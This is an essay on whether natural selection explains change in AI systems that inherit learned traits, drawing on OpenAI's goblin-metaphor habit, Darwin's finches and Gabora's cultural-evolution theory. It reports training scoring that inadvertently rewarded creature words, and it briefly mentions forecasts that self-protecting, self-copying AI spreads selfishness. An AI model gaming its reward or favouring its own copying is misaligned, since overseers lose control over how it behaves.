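# Does natural selection explain change in AI systems that pass on what they learn?

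## How natural selection explains change, and what it means to inherit acquired traits

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some variants leave more successors than others. Darwin proposed it to explain the traits of plants and animals, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution*, he also thought it applied to words and grammatical forms. Some researchers now apply it to AI systems. People copy some versions of a system more than others, so the traits of the most-copied versions should become common. But AI systems can also pass on what they have learned, which animals mostly cannot do through their genes. Theorists disagree about how much this matters. The psychologist Liane Gabora argues in *An Evolutionary Framework for Cultural Change* (2013) that selection cannot explain change when acquired traits are inherited.

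OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found a habit in its own models that illustrates the problem. A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds to its input. During training, a program gives the network examples to imitate, or scores its answers, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to make the wanted kind of answer more likely.

OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors with GPT-5.1, in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that launch, and traces the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could switch on. To teach the style, OpenAI had scored answers for how well they fitted it, and the scoring inadvertently favoured creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, answers with "goblin"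 or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Yet as goblins became more common during training in answers produced under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers produced without those instructions.

The habit then appeared in a successor, meaning a later version built with weights, training data, memory or code from an earlier one. OpenAI reuses some model-written answers as examples for further training, and a search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Nobody wanted this, and OpenAI doesn't describe any stage at which models that tended to mention goblins competed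 with models that didn't and won.

GPT-5.5 picked up the habit, but exactly how is less certain. It began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so it may have learned part of the habit anew from the same faulty scoring rather than from the creature examples. Separating the two sources would require a version of GPT-5.5 trained without those examples, and OpenAI reports no such version.

AI systems can also pass on learned habits in ways other than reused answers. Developers can copy a model's weights and continue training from there. In distillation, they train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, so the student learns the teacher's behavior without receiving its weights. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks over many steps. It may keep notes, skills or records to read later, known as agent memory, which someone can give to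 the next version as a file.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Whether the goblins spread by natural selection depends on what natural selection requires. The summary that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, set three conditions:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
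- Differences in reproduction: individuals of different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

While these three conditions hold, the population will evolve. In a 1985 rewording, which appears in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin stated the heredity condition in terms of traits: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. He also called the three conditions necessary as well as sufficient.

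The medium ground finches of Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos, meet all three. The biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant were studying them when a drought struck in 1977. Plants produced few seeds, the small seeds ran short, and only birds with large beaks could crack the big, hard ones that remained. The population fell from about 1,400 to a few hundred. The Open University's *Natural selection in Darwin's finches* gives the average beak size, measured from top to bottom, as 9.2 mm before the drought, 9.9 mm among the survivors, and about 9.7 mm once the birds were breeding again. Beaks already varied before the drought, so the average could rise without any single finch changing.

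An explanation of this kind, which accounts for change over generations by variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, is a selectionist model, and its great attraction is that it can predict. Biologists use a short formula, the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

Here *S*, the selection differential, is the survivors' average minus the whole population's average before the deaths. In 1977 it was 9.9 − 9.2 = 0.7 mm. The heritability, *h*², is the fraction of that difference that reappears in the offspring. *R*, the change from one generation to the next, was about 0.5 mm, which implies a heritability of roughly 0.7.

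Working backwards like that can't test the model, because a test needs a separate estimate of heritability. The Grants had one by 2004, when drought struck again. By then a bigger species, the large ground finch, had settled on the island, and it ate the large seeds faster than the medium ground finches could. As little rain fell as in 1977, but this time the large-beaked medium ground finches starved. From the pattern of deaths and the heritability of beak size, Grant and Grant (2006), in *Evolution of Character Displacement in Darwin's Finches*, calculated an expected fall in average beak size of between 0.66 and 1.00 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely a trait varies in a population). The observed fall was 0.70, near the bottom of the range, and Grant and Grant attribute a small part of it to food supply and crowding rather than genes. This is still a good result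 for a model that uses only which birds died and how closely chicks take after their parents, and nothing that the finches learned during the drought.

Lewontin's conditions also allow for many mechanisms, which is why people can apply them to AI. Offspring may resemble their parents because of genes or culture. Nor does selection require a struggle over scarce resources. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use, where selection occurs because one strain divides faster. So the lack of an open contest between goblin-prone and goblin-free models does not by itself rule out selection. But there is no sign that models with more goblins left more successors *because* of the goblins.

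Natural selection could apply to the answers instead of the models, since Lewontin allowed the same reasoning for molecules, cells, species and even ecosystems. OpenAI's models produced varied answers, the scoring favoured some of them, and the favoured ones became examples from which later models produced more of the same. That comes close to meeting all three conditions. But it would be misleading to conclude that the models evolved by natural selection, because answers can be selected without any selection among models. Any claim about selection in AI therefore has to specify which population is meant.

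### Acquired traits and the Weismann barrier

Suppose every finch on Daphne Major had thickened its beak by cracking hard seeds, and the chicks had hatched with the thicker beaks. Average beak thickness would have increased without any finch dying. With no selection, a biologist would have entered *S* = 0 into the breeder's equation and wrongly predicted no change.

The thickened beak in this story is an acquired trait, one that an individual gains after it comes into existence. Zou's encyclopaedia entry *The Germ-Plasm*, about the German biologist August Weismann's book of that name, lists environmental factors, disease and training as sources of such traits. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, writing in the early nineteenth century, believed that offspring inherit them, so passing acquired traits to successors is usually called Lamarckian inheritance. The name is a little unfair,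 since the belief was common before Lamarck, and Darwin shared it. Darwin proposed that particles from all over the body, which he called gemmules, collect in the reproductive organs and carry the changes into the next generation.

Weismann rejected the inheritance of acquired traits. From the 1880s he argued that only germ cells, the line of cells that gives rise to eggs and sperm, carry hereditary material to the next generation, so changes in the body's other cells are not inherited. Biologists now call this separation the Weismann barrier. A blacksmith's children would not inherit strong arms built up through work, because the work changes muscle cells and the children descend from germ cells.

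Weismann also ran an experiment in which he cut the tails off white mice for five generations, and all 901 of their young had normal tails. The result hurt Lamarck's reputation considerably, but Koonin and Wolf (2009), in *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, point out that it arguably did not test Lamarck's idea, because he had written about useful changes that come from using an organ, not injuries like a severed tail.

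The better evidence comes from how embryos develop, and it supports the barrier in only some branches of life. Vertebrates and many other animals set their germ cells apart in the embryo, according to *Mutations in coral soma and sperm imply lifelong stem cell renewal*, while plants, sponges, and corals and their relatives do not. *Can Unicellular Organisms Sequester a Germline?* explains that a plant's reproductive cells form from tissue that has been growing for years, so a mutation in a growing shoot can end up in the seeds. Even in animals, the barrier is not quite complete. *An intergenerational lipid memory of the social environment in C. elegans* reviews evidence, some of it from a small roundworm, that a parent's surroundings can alter its offspring's physiology without changing the DNA sequence.

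The barrier lets biologists ignore learning in finches. A neural network has no such barrier, because training changes the weights and developers copy those weights. However, a chatbot's weights usually stay fixed while it talks to people, so whatever it picks up in a conversation disappears unless someone saves it to memory or trains on the transcript. This limit is an engineering decision that a developer can quickly reverse.

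### What "Lamarckian" can mean

People who call a process Lamarckian may mean that offspring inherit acquired traits, that variation arises in useful directions, or that change comes from effort or intention. Lamarck believed something like all of these, along with a built-in tendency towards perfection. *From Environmental Epigenetics to the Inheritance of Acquired Traits* objects to modern writers calling just one of these ideas Lamarckian. The habit is too settled to stop now, but it makes arguments about AI harder to follow, because a process can fit one meaning of the word without fitting the others.

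An acquired trait can be inherited whether or not it is useful. The goblins were useless, but they still appeared in the next model. The idea needs limits, or anything contagious would count as inheritance. In *Social Evolution is Lamarckian*, the economist Hodgson gives the example of a dog that catches fleas and passes them to another dog. Nobody would call the fleas an inherited trait. Hodgson concludes that talk of Lamarckian inheritance makes sense only where we can distinguish the individual from the instructions that guide its development, as biologists distinguish an organism from its genes, and where a change in the individual gets into those instructions. Copied weights fit this fairly well. Distillation fits less well, because the student model learns from the teacher's behaviour, much as a pupil learns a language by imitating someone who speaks it. Hodgson finds the word "Lamarckian"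 misleading for that kind of learning, though not strictly wrong.

Directed variation is a claim about where new traits come from. In the standard Darwinian picture, variants arise without regard to what would be useful, and the environment only affects which of them last. Koonin and Wolf reserve "Lamarckian" for cases where the environment causes a heritable change in particular genes, and the change helps the organism cope with what caused it. Their example is CRISPR-Cas, a defence system in many bacteria that cuts a fragment out of an invading virus's DNA, stores it at a set place in the bacterium's genome, and uses the stored copy to recognise and destroy that virus later. The bacterium's descendants inherit both the fragment and the immunity. Environmental stress can also make bacteria mutate faster, but the content of those mutations is random, and Koonin and Wolf call this only "quasi-Lamarckian".

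Effort and intention are a separate matter, as when a giraffe stretches for high leaves or an engineer sets out to fix a fault. Darwin, according to *Freudarwin*, rejected the idea that an animal's needs could give it a new organ through repeated effort, yet accepted that offspring could inherit some reflexes their ancestors had acquired. CRISPR-Cas produces useful changes without effort or intention. OpenAI clearly intended to produce a playful style, but got goblins, which it had not intended.

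None of these ideas excludes selection. Bacteria with the right viral fragment survive an attack that kills their neighbours, so a Lamarckian change can supply the variation that selection acts on. The fragments seem to decay quickly once the virus is gone, because a single mutation ruins them and nothing then kills the bacteria that carry ruined copies. Hodgson says that Lamarckism and Darwinism are not rivals. How much each explains will differ from case to case.

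### Random drift and behavioural drift

Populations also change by chance, without selection or inherited learning. If a storm kills four finches out of ten, and three of the four happen to have large beaks, the average beak size falls even though large beaks were no disadvantage in the storm. Biologists call such chance changes in the frequency of variants random drift. Drift matters most in small populations, where a few accidents can shift an average.

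Writers on AI also use "drift" in the term "behavioural drift", which means unintended change in an AI system's behaviour or aims across versions. The goblins are a clear case, and chance had little to do with them, since a scoring rule pushed in the same direction in about three quarters of the datasets that OpenAI audited. Unlike random drift, which is a cause of change, behavioural drift is an outcome, and its cause might be selection, inherited learning, luck or some mixture.

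### What forecasts of dangerous AI assume

The cause of change matters because some forecasts of dangerous AI rely on selection. If systems that protect themselves and get themselves copied leave more successors, selfishness should spread whatever their developers prefer. Where change has another cause, such a forecast may predict selfish traits even though copying doesn't depend on them, or miss harmful traits that spread without benefiting the systems that have them.

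Something like the second case has happened in humans. In nineteenth-century Italy, the average number of children per woman fell from about five to about two. Selection can hardly explain this, since women with small families left fewer descendants. The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman argued instead that women learned the preference from their peers and from their mothers' generation. In their model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, selection would have kept large families in place if women had simply adopted the most common family size around them. The new preference could spread only if women tended to adopt it while it was still rare. Forecasting such a change therefore requires knowing how people learn from each other as well as who has the most children.

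A breeder who dislikes a trait stops breeding from the animals that have it. OpenAI instead retired the Nerdy personality, removed the scoring that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit, so OpenAI gave it an instruction against goblins in Codex, the company's coding tool. The company never had to choose between rival models, and an observer who had tracked only which models won the most users would have had no reason to expect the goblins.

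## Gabora's argument that selection needs acquired traits to be discarded

If finch chicks inherited beaks that their parents had thickened by cracking seeds, the breeder's equation would give the wrong answer. Gabora concludes more generally that natural selection explains change only where acquired traits are discarded. She accepts that it explains most of what happens to plants and animals, but for decades she has argued with researchers who treat human culture as a second Darwinian process. Her book on the origin and evolution of culture, *Dawn of the Creative Mind*, is due in January 2027, according to her home page.

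The most explicit version of the argument comes from Gabora (2018), in *Why Cognitive Science is Needed for a Viable Theoretical Framework*, who breaks its main part into fourteen steps. Shortened, and joined with her remarks there about early life, they come to this:

1. Darwin's theory answers a puzzle: how do lineages build up adaptive change when the traits that organisms acquire during their lives vanish with each generation?
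2. Acquired traits vanish because organisms reproduce by means of a self-assembly code, a set of instructions with two uses. Organisms carry out the instructions to build a body, and they copy the instructions, without carrying them out, to make the next generation.
3. Acquired change is fast, because it can happen at any moment in a life. Selection is slow, because it takes generations.
4. Where a lineage keeps its acquired changes, they therefore drown out the changes due to selection.
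5. Human culture has no self-assembly code and keeps its acquired changes. So did the earliest life.
6. Natural selection therefore doesn't explain how culture or the earliest life evolved.

Gabora uses "evolution" to mean cumulative, adaptive, open-ended change, whatever produces it. This lets her say that culture evolves while denying that it evolves by selection. Her definition of selection is unusually narrow because it covers only variation that arises at random, whereas Lewontin's conditions place no restriction on how variation arises.

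The history in step 1 is a little shaky, since Darwin accepted the inheritance of acquired traits and proposed gemmules to explain it. Gabora knows this and treats the gemmules as a separate, unsuccessful idea. The problem matters little to her argument, because a theory devised for one puzzle may also solve others. In *Evolutionary Approaches to Creativity*, Gabora and Kaufman (2010) raise this objection themselves, asking whether selection might work outside biology even if only biology has the puzzle. They answer that it can't, because acquired change is too fast. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that acquired change drowns out selection.

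### One code, two uses

Gabora takes the idea of a self-assembly code from the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied what a machine would need to build another like itself. His design has a constructor, which reads the instructions and builds the new machine, and a duplicator, which copies the instructions into the new machine without reading them. In *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution*, Gabora (2011) loosely describes these two uses of the instructions as "now we make a body" and "now we make something that can *itself* make a body".

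A 3D printer could carry a file describing itself, use the file to print a second printer, and then copy the file into the second printer's memory. If somebody dents the first printer's casing, the second comes out without a dent, because the file doesn't describe it. A printer that copied itself by scanning its own casing would reproduce the dent. DNA is like the file, and acquired traits such as a mother's tattoo or the blacksmith's strong arms are like the dent.

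Mutations change the DNA that offspring inherit, but Gabora doesn't call them acquired. In *Cumulative, Adaptive, Open-ended Change through Self-Other Reorganization* (2024), she and the mathematician Mike Steel use the word only for changes outside the genome. Without that restriction the argument would fail, because natural selection depends on inherited mutations.

Gabora also draws on John Holland, who invented the genetic algorithm, a program that solves problems by generating random variants and breeding from the best. She credits him with three principles of natural selection: the environment can't alter the inherited information, genotype and phenotype are clearly distinct, and acquired traits don't pass to offspring. None of these is among Lewontin's conditions. When critics complained that she had added requirements, Gabora answered in *Reply to Commentaries on An Evolutionary Framework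 for Cultural Change* (2013) that she requires shielded inheritance only for evolution *through natural selection*. In her view, organisms without it evolve by another process. A reader who starts from Lewontin will probably say that such organisms evolve by natural selection with an unusual kind of heredity, so the dispute is partly about which definition to use.

### How much acquired change is too much

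In 2011 Gabora wrote that natural selection "only works as an explanation when acquired change is negligible", and the 2018 paper specifies that it must be negligible compared with the change that selection produces. A single inherited acquired trait therefore doesn't rule out selection. She thinks natural selection is a reasonable approximation in biology because exceptions, such as the parental effects in roundworms, are small.

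Gabora's condition is a matter of degree, as the finches show. In 1977 selection raised their average beak size by about 0.5 mm in a generation. If practice at cracking seeds had added another 0.01 mm and the chicks had inherited it, selection would have accounted for 98% of the change, and a biologist could have ignored the practice. If practice had added 2 mm instead, selection would have accounted for only a fifth. Gabora gives no figure at which selection stops being a useful explanation, and it is hard to see how she could, since how much a fifth of the change matters depends on what somebody wants to predict.

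The 2018 paper concludes, however, that acquired traits must explain cultural evolution *entirely*. Gabora defines an inherited trait as one that passes through a self-assembly code, and she holds that culture has no such code, so every cultural trait is acquired by definition. This settles what to call traits that people learn from each other, but not whether some of them spread because people copy them more than others.

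The speed of acquired change doesn't settle the matter either, because fast changes can cancel out, as when one singer adds a verse to a song and the next one drops it. Gabora and Kaufman answer that people change ideas using strategy and intuition, so the changes tend to push in a direction. But their account of a cultural generation raises a harder problem. They say a new generation of an idea begins whenever it passes from one person to another. If Ana tells Ben a joke and Ben improves it before telling Cleo, the improvement is an acquired trait of the joke. Such generations can be minutes long, so selection among jokes can be fast too. A good joke may reach a thousand people in a day while a bad one gets no further than Ben. Selection is slow in finches because they take time to grow up and breed. Whether acquired change outpaces selection in culture therefore has to be measured, and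 the answer may differ between jokes and, say, religions.

Gabora's second argument, which she considers the weaker one, is about randomness. If an inventor mostly comes up with good designs, then good designs are common because of how the inventor thinks, not because bad ones died out. She admits that selection could still explain some of the change, since people might pick the best of what inventors produce.

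### Culture, early life and the Darwinian threshold

Gabora argues that culture has plenty of instructions but no *self*-assembly instructions. For example, a musician who follows a score produces music, not another score, and a builder who follows a city plan produces a city. Culture also keeps acquired traits. Once somebody had thought of putting a handle on a cup, later potters could start from cups with handles. When a reviewer suggested natural language as a cultural self-assembly code, Gabora replied that a language is not a set of instructions for making more languages, and that culture lacks the sign of such a code, which is the loss of acquired traits.

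Some of Gabora's evidence is that ideas from separate traditions often merge, whereas species seldom rejoin after they split, so their history branches like a tree. Gabora and Steel (2021), in *An Evolutionary Process without Variation and Selection*, cite work on the Baltic psaltery, a plucked string instrument. A network method that allowed for merging and included sacred markings as well as physical features resolved ambiguities that a tree-based method had left. This is decent evidence that musical traditions mix, but it doesn't show that selection is absent, because mixing and selection can occur together. Bacteria swap genes so freely that three genomes of *Escherichia coli* share fewer than 40% of their genes, yet selection still acts on bacteria. Gabora herself notes that selection can spread a gene acquired by such a swap.

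She thinks the earliest life, like culture, did not evolve by natural selection. A self-assembly code is too complex to have been there at the start, so she favours the hypothesis that life began as a set of molecules that helped to make one another. Evolution by natural selection began later, at what she calls the Darwinian threshold.

The microbiologist Carl Woese introduced the term in 2002. According to *Darwin's goldmine is still open*, a defence of variation and selection, he pictured cells before the threshold as loosely organised and modular, able to take in one another's parts without harm. Innovations spread through the whole biosphere almost at once, stable lineages could not form, and the cells were too alike to compete. The article *Carl Woese* explains that the threshold is the point at which genes begin to pass mainly from parent to offspring rather than between neighbours.

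Gabora uses the term more broadly, for any change from non-selectionist to selectionist evolution, and says that crossing the threshold requires a self-assembly code. Her version differs slightly from Woese's, in which early cells already had genes and the threshold changed how those genes travelled. She sees no evidence that culture has crossed it, though she allows that it may be on the way. Even then, the crossing might not come soon. Kalin Vetsigian, who modelled the crossing for early life with Woese and Nigel Goldenfeld, has guessed that it took something like 100 million years.

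The model by Vetsigian and his colleagues, on which Gabora relies, also contains more selection than her use of it suggests. According to *Biphasic patterns of diversification and the emergence of modules*, communities of early cells in that model compete for limited resources, and those whose new parts work better tend to survive. Gene swapping overwhelms inheritance from parent to offspring within each community, but ordinary selection acts between communities.

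*Horizontal transfer of code fragments between protocells*, a later simulation study, goes further in her direction. It notes that earlier computer models all started from parent-to-offspring descent, and it tests what happens without it. Its method comes from research on how a language gains structure as people learn it from each other. It reports that transfer between cells can account for the origin of the genetic code without such descent. If this is right, something as intricate as the genetic code can arise before there are lineages for selection to favour.

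### Self-Other Reorganisation

Gabora thinks that a process she calls Self-Other Reorganisation came before the threshold and drives culture now. In this process, a network of parts rearranges itself internally and exchanges parts with other networks. The network must generate new parts through interactions among the ones it has. It must also be able to piece together another network like itself by duplicating parts haphazardly, without a code. This copying is much less exact than copying DNA, and it keeps acquired changes.

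The formal version uses a type of network that chemists and mathematicians developed to study the origin of life, the "reflexively autocatalytic and foodset-generated" network, or RAF. The foodset is whatever the network has to begin with. A set of reactions forms a RAF if it meets two conditions:

- Something in the foodset, or something that the reactions produce, catalyses every reaction.
- The reactions can build all their ingredients starting from the foodset.

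Gabora and Steel's 2024 paper gives a small example of how a RAF keeps itself going. An outside stimulus triggers a reaction that makes a product, d₁. One of the network's original ingredients triggers another reaction, which makes d₂. Because d₂ can also trigger the reaction that makes d₁, the network will carry on if the stimulus disappears.

For a mind, the ingredients are memories and concepts, and the reactions are thoughts that combine them. If Alice thinks up an idea, it is one of her acquired traits. When she explains it to Bob, it joins his foodset and may trigger an idea of his own. *How Does Culture Evolve?* (Gabora, 2024) contrasts the survival of the fittest with the "transformation of all". In this account, people's whole view of the world is what evolves, and songs and tools are only its products.

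### A population that improves without births, deaths or competition

Gabora and Steel (2021) give what they call an existence proof that evolution can happen without variation or selection. They start with a group of N identical RAFs, which might be primitive cells or minds. None of them is born, dies or competes with another. A new stimulus sets off reactions in one of them, which leads it to release a product, *p*, that benefits it. The product spreads to the others and benefits them too. In one of them, *p* sets off further reactions that yield a better version, *p*′, which also spreads, and so on. The group ends with the same members it started with, all of them better off.

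Each entity generates products at a rate λ, and products spread through the group at a rate ρ. To generate a product, an entity either starts a new one or modifies the latest version of one it already has, and all the options are equally likely. An entity whose latest versions are *p*′, *q* and *r*″ can modify any of the three or start a new product, each with probability 1/4. A product's complexity is the number of steps that went into it, so *p* has complexity 1 and *p*′ has complexity 2.

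If products spread much faster than new ones appear, every entity has the latest version of every product, and a group of N entities behaves like one entity working N times as fast. If products hardly spread, the N entities are working alone. The total amount of work is the same on average. Gabora and Steel ask how complex the best products become in each case.

They picture the products as balls in an urn, which starts with one white ball. Drawing the white ball stands for starting a new product, and it goes back in with a ball of a new colour. Drawing a coloured ball stands for modifying a product, and a darker ball of the same colour replaces it. A darker ball represents a more complex product.

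When the urn holds *k* colours, it holds *k* + 1 balls, so it takes about *k* + 1 draws to hit the white one and gain another colour. Collecting *k* colours therefore takes roughly

1 + 2 + … + *k* ≈ *k*²/2

draws. Turned round, this means that after *n* draws the urn holds only about √(2*n*) colours. Almost all of the *n* draws went into darkening those few, so a typical colour has darkened about

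*n* / √(2*n*) = √(*n*/2)

times. At least one colour must be as dark as the average. A group that shares everything makes about *n* = Nλ*t* draws in a time *t*, so if λ and *t* stay fixed while the group gets larger, the complexity of the best product grows at least as fast as √N.

Entities that don't share each have their own urn and make about λ*t* draws, however many others there are. A product's complexity can't exceed the number of draws its maker has made. A larger group helps only because it is more likely to include a member that has made unusually many draws. Such members are very rare, because the chance of making *k* draws eventually falls faster than exponentially as *k* rises. Making the group ten times larger therefore adds at most a roughly constant amount to the complexity of the best product, so that complexity grows no faster than about log N.

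For N = 10,000, √N is 100 and the natural logarithm of N is about 9. For a million entities, √N rises to 1,000 and the logarithm only to about 14. These figures compare rates of growth. They don't predict how complex a product will be, which also depends on λ and *t*. For instance, if each entity takes one step on average, the busiest of 10,000 isolated entities will probably have taken six or seven steps, while a typical product in a sharing group of that size will have gone through about 70. Sharing leads to more complex products because entities that work alone keep starting from the beginning.

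But the proof of the √N result requires each product to reach everybody before the next one appears, which leaves less time as the group grows. If each entity generates one product a day, a group of 10,000 generates one about every nine seconds. Gabora and Steel expect slower sharing to produce cumulative change too, as long as it isn't too slow, but they don't work out how complexity would then grow with N.

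### Where the improvement comes from

The urn model does not measure whether a product is useful. Gabora and Steel stipulate that *p* brings a benefit and that *p*′ brings a greater one, but the mathematics would be the same if every darker ball stood for a worse product. The √N result therefore concerns only how many modifications accumulate, and Gabora and Steel assume separately that these are improvements. Zachar, Máté and Számadó (2024) make this their central objection in *Tautology explains evolution without variation and selection*.

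Gabora and Steel deny it in their 2024 reply, saying that harmful stimuli and products can occur but are less likely than helpful ones to become part of a stable network. Their example is a man in psychotherapy who came to believe "I am stupid" after his wife called him a moron. His therapist praises his problem-solving and laughs at his jokes, he forms new beliefs about himself, and the old one weakens. He never had to produce a range of possible beliefs for the therapist to choose from.

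This is a reasonable picture of how one person changes, but it doesn't fix the model. The balls in the urn have no internal network that could keep harmful products out, and λ and ρ stay the same whatever a product does. A belief can also fit into a network without being useful. "I am stupid" was part of a stable network before the therapy began. Gabora and Steel cite confirmation bias, people's tendency to take in what agrees with their existing beliefs, as a sign that minds work the way they describe, but it protects false beliefs as well as true ones. The man gets better because his therapist knows which remarks are likely to help, so the adaptation comes from her knowledge, and the model doesn't explain where such knowledge comes from.

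Gabora's computer simulations contain a source of improvement. In EVOC, a program she has used for years, artificial agents invent actions and imitate their neighbours. In an early experiment with the program's predecessor, agents that only imitated made no progress. Agents that only invented improved, but the best results required a balance of both. An EVOC agent imitates a neighbour when the neighbour's action is fitter than its own, by a standard the programmer set, so fitter actions get more copies. By Lewontin's conditions that is selection among actions, even though no agent is born or dies, just as OpenAI's scoring could select among answers without any selection among models. Gabora would reply that the minds evolve, not the actions.

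The 2021 model does establish the narrower claim that a population can keep improving without any member leaving more successors than another, if some other process already makes changes useful. We therefore can't infer from a population's steady improvement that selection among its members caused it. But natural selection also explains why finches' beaks came to suit the seeds, and Gabora and Steel's model includes no comparable explanation.

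### What Gabora has written about AI

In their 2024 reply, Gabora and Steel use ChatGPT as an example of adaptive change without selection. They classify its training as statistical learning, with no equivalent of natural selection. They discuss only the training of a single model and don't examine whether what it learned is passed on to a later version.

In *Building Artificial Intelligence with Creative Agency and Self-hood*, Gabora and Bach (2024) asked what an AI system would need to have a self. Their answer was an autocatalytic structure, one whose parts generate and sustain the whole. They state that "current AIs are not autocatalytic", but think that building one that is would be difficult but perhaps possible. Self-Other Reorganisation requires networks of this kind, so by Gabora's own account it doesn't describe today's AI systems.

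Gabora does not apply her argument in any of these papers to AI systems that improve themselves or pass learned changes to their successors. Someone could apply her claim that retained acquired change overwhelms selection to AI without adopting her theory of what happens instead, but they would have to decide whether anything in an AI system counts as a self-assembly code. They would also have to show that the effect of inherited learning is large compared with that of selection, because her condition is a matter of degree and the relative sizes of the two effects may vary between AI systems.

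## Objections from theorists of cultural evolution, and Gabora's replies

Most of Gabora's critics accept that people pass on what they learn, often after altering it, but think selection can still explain how culture changes. The two sides disagree partly about what "selection" means and partly about how much selection and learning each contribute, and they often argue about both at once.

### Random variation and protected germ cells

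The anthropologists Mark Madsen and Carl Lipo complained, in a commentary on Gabora's 2013 paper, that she adds unnecessary conditions to natural selection. They relied on Lewontin's three. Gabora (2008), in *The Cultural Evolution of Socially Situated Cognition*, gives a longer list. She says that natural selection applies only if:

- the members of a population replicate themselves;
- some members disappear and new ones replace them;
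- members compete for scarce resources;
- their innate, heritable traits vary at random;
- acquired traits don't pass to offspring, or cause negligible change compared with selection.

Lewontin's two strains of bacteria would fail this test, since they don't compete for anything scarce and no bacterium needs to die. So Gabora's definition is narrower than Lewontin's, even setting aside acquired traits.

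Madsen and Lipo also pointed out that separate germ cells evolved late in the history of life, and that natural selection "proceeds handily" in many organisms without them. Gabora answered this objection by saying that such organisms evolve by another process, which she called communal exchange and later developed into Self-Other Reorganisation.

If this reply were right, natural selection could not explain how flowers came to suit the insects that pollinate them, because plants, like corals, don't set their germ cells apart early. The reply also fits badly with Gabora and Steel's later decision not to count mutations as acquired, which means that a plant whose seeds carry a mutation from a growing shoot has passed on nothing acquired. Gabora's argument only needs inherited *non-genetic* change to be small, so she could drop the demand for protected germ cells without weakening it.

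The self-assembly code looks unnecessary too. Zachar and colleagues cite Sol Spiegelman's experiments on "nude" replicators, strands of RNA that multiplied in a test tube. The strands didn't build bodies, so they had no use for assembly instructions, but the ones that copied faster still took over.

Gabora has a better case on random variation. She argues that when people invent things on purpose, selection explains little of the resulting change. Mutation isn't perfectly random either, since some mutations occur more often than others, but she considers such biases tiny compared with the effect of human design.

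Suppose 90 out of 100 inventors arrive at the same good design. Selection can then add at most ten percentage points to its share. But if 90 follow a fashion and produce a bad design while the other 10 produce the good one, selection could still raise the good design's share from 10% to 100%. Purposeful variation therefore severely limits how much selection can change only when inventors aim for the qualities that later get a design copied. This is a good reason to expect selection to matter less in some parts of culture, but not a reason to define selection as requiring variation to be random.

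### Adaptation without exact copies

In 2008 Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson listed five misunderstandings about cultural evolution. One was the belief that culture can adapt by selection only if people copy ideas as exactly as cells copy DNA. Henrich and Boyd had already argued against this belief in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002), using three mathematical models. They were answering anthropologists such as Dan Sperber, who held that people reconstruct ideas instead of copying them, and that this reconstruction overwhelms selection. Gabora's claim that acquired change overwhelms selection is similar enough that the models are relevant to it.

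One model applies to sharecropping, in which a farmer gives the landowner part of the crop in return for using the land. In Illinois most of these contracts give the landowner either half the crop or two thirds. Suppose everyone has an opinion about the fair share, on a scale from 0 (half) to 1 (two thirds). Simple fractions are easier to remember, so a person who copies an opinion below 0.6 moves it halfway towards 0, and a person who copies one above 0.6 moves it halfway towards 1. People also copy someone at 1 about 5% more often than someone at 0, perhaps because those who believe in the two-thirds contract are more successful.

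The reshaping is ten times as strong as the preference. But within about five rounds of copying, almost everyone is close to 0 or 1, and then the reshaping has nearly nothing left to do. A person who copies a 0 gets a 0, and a person who copies a 1 gets a 1. Only the fraction of people at 1, called *p*, keeps changing. If *s* is the strength of the preference, here 0.05, then in each round *p* rises by

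Δ*p* = *s* *p*(1 − *p*) / (1 + *s* *p*).

If *p* starts at 40%, it rises by only about one percentage point in the first round but passes 95% after about 70 rounds, so the weaker force determines where the population ends up.

Henrich and Boyd's result therefore contradicts any general rule that faster change overwhelms selection. But the result requires at least two resting places. With only one, reshaping would bring everybody there, leaving no differences for selection to act on. The result also wouldn't hold for people who keep inventing and never settle, which is how Gabora pictures creative minds.

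In another of the models, each person holds one of two ideas, A or B, and learners have a 20% chance of misreading which one a person holds. If each learner copies one person, a population in which everyone holds A falls to 80% A after one generation and 68% after two, and ends up evenly split. If each learner instead observes ten people and adopts whichever idea seems more common, the share holding A stays at about 98%. A tradition can therefore survive even when learners are bad at copying. Henrich and Boyd admit that weak selection has little effect under these conditions, because errors and conformity also act on the population.

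The remaining model concerns a skill such as making arrows. Everybody tries to copy the best maker. Most end up worse, typically by an amount α, but their attempts vary, and a lucky few do better than the person they copied. If β measures how much the attempts vary, then in a group of *N* learners the average skill changes each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

With a typical loss of 5 units and a β of 1, a group of 1,000 that copies its best maker gains about 2.5 units of skill per generation. If its members copied at random, the group would lose about 4.4. Groups smaller than about 83 lose skill even when they copy the best maker. Henrich has used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost some technologies over the last 8,000 years after a sudden fall in population. All the skill in this model is acquired, and it accumulates only because people are choosy about whom they copy.

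Gabora countered in 2008 that the question is whether such a model is "coming up with things like hopscotch and wedding vows". In her *Five Clarifications*, she added that a model can use the mathematics of replicators without involving natural selection, because that mathematics ignores the difference between carrying out a code and copying it. In 2013 she objected that Henrich and Boyd generate variation through random copying errors, so their work can't show that selection operates on non-random variation.

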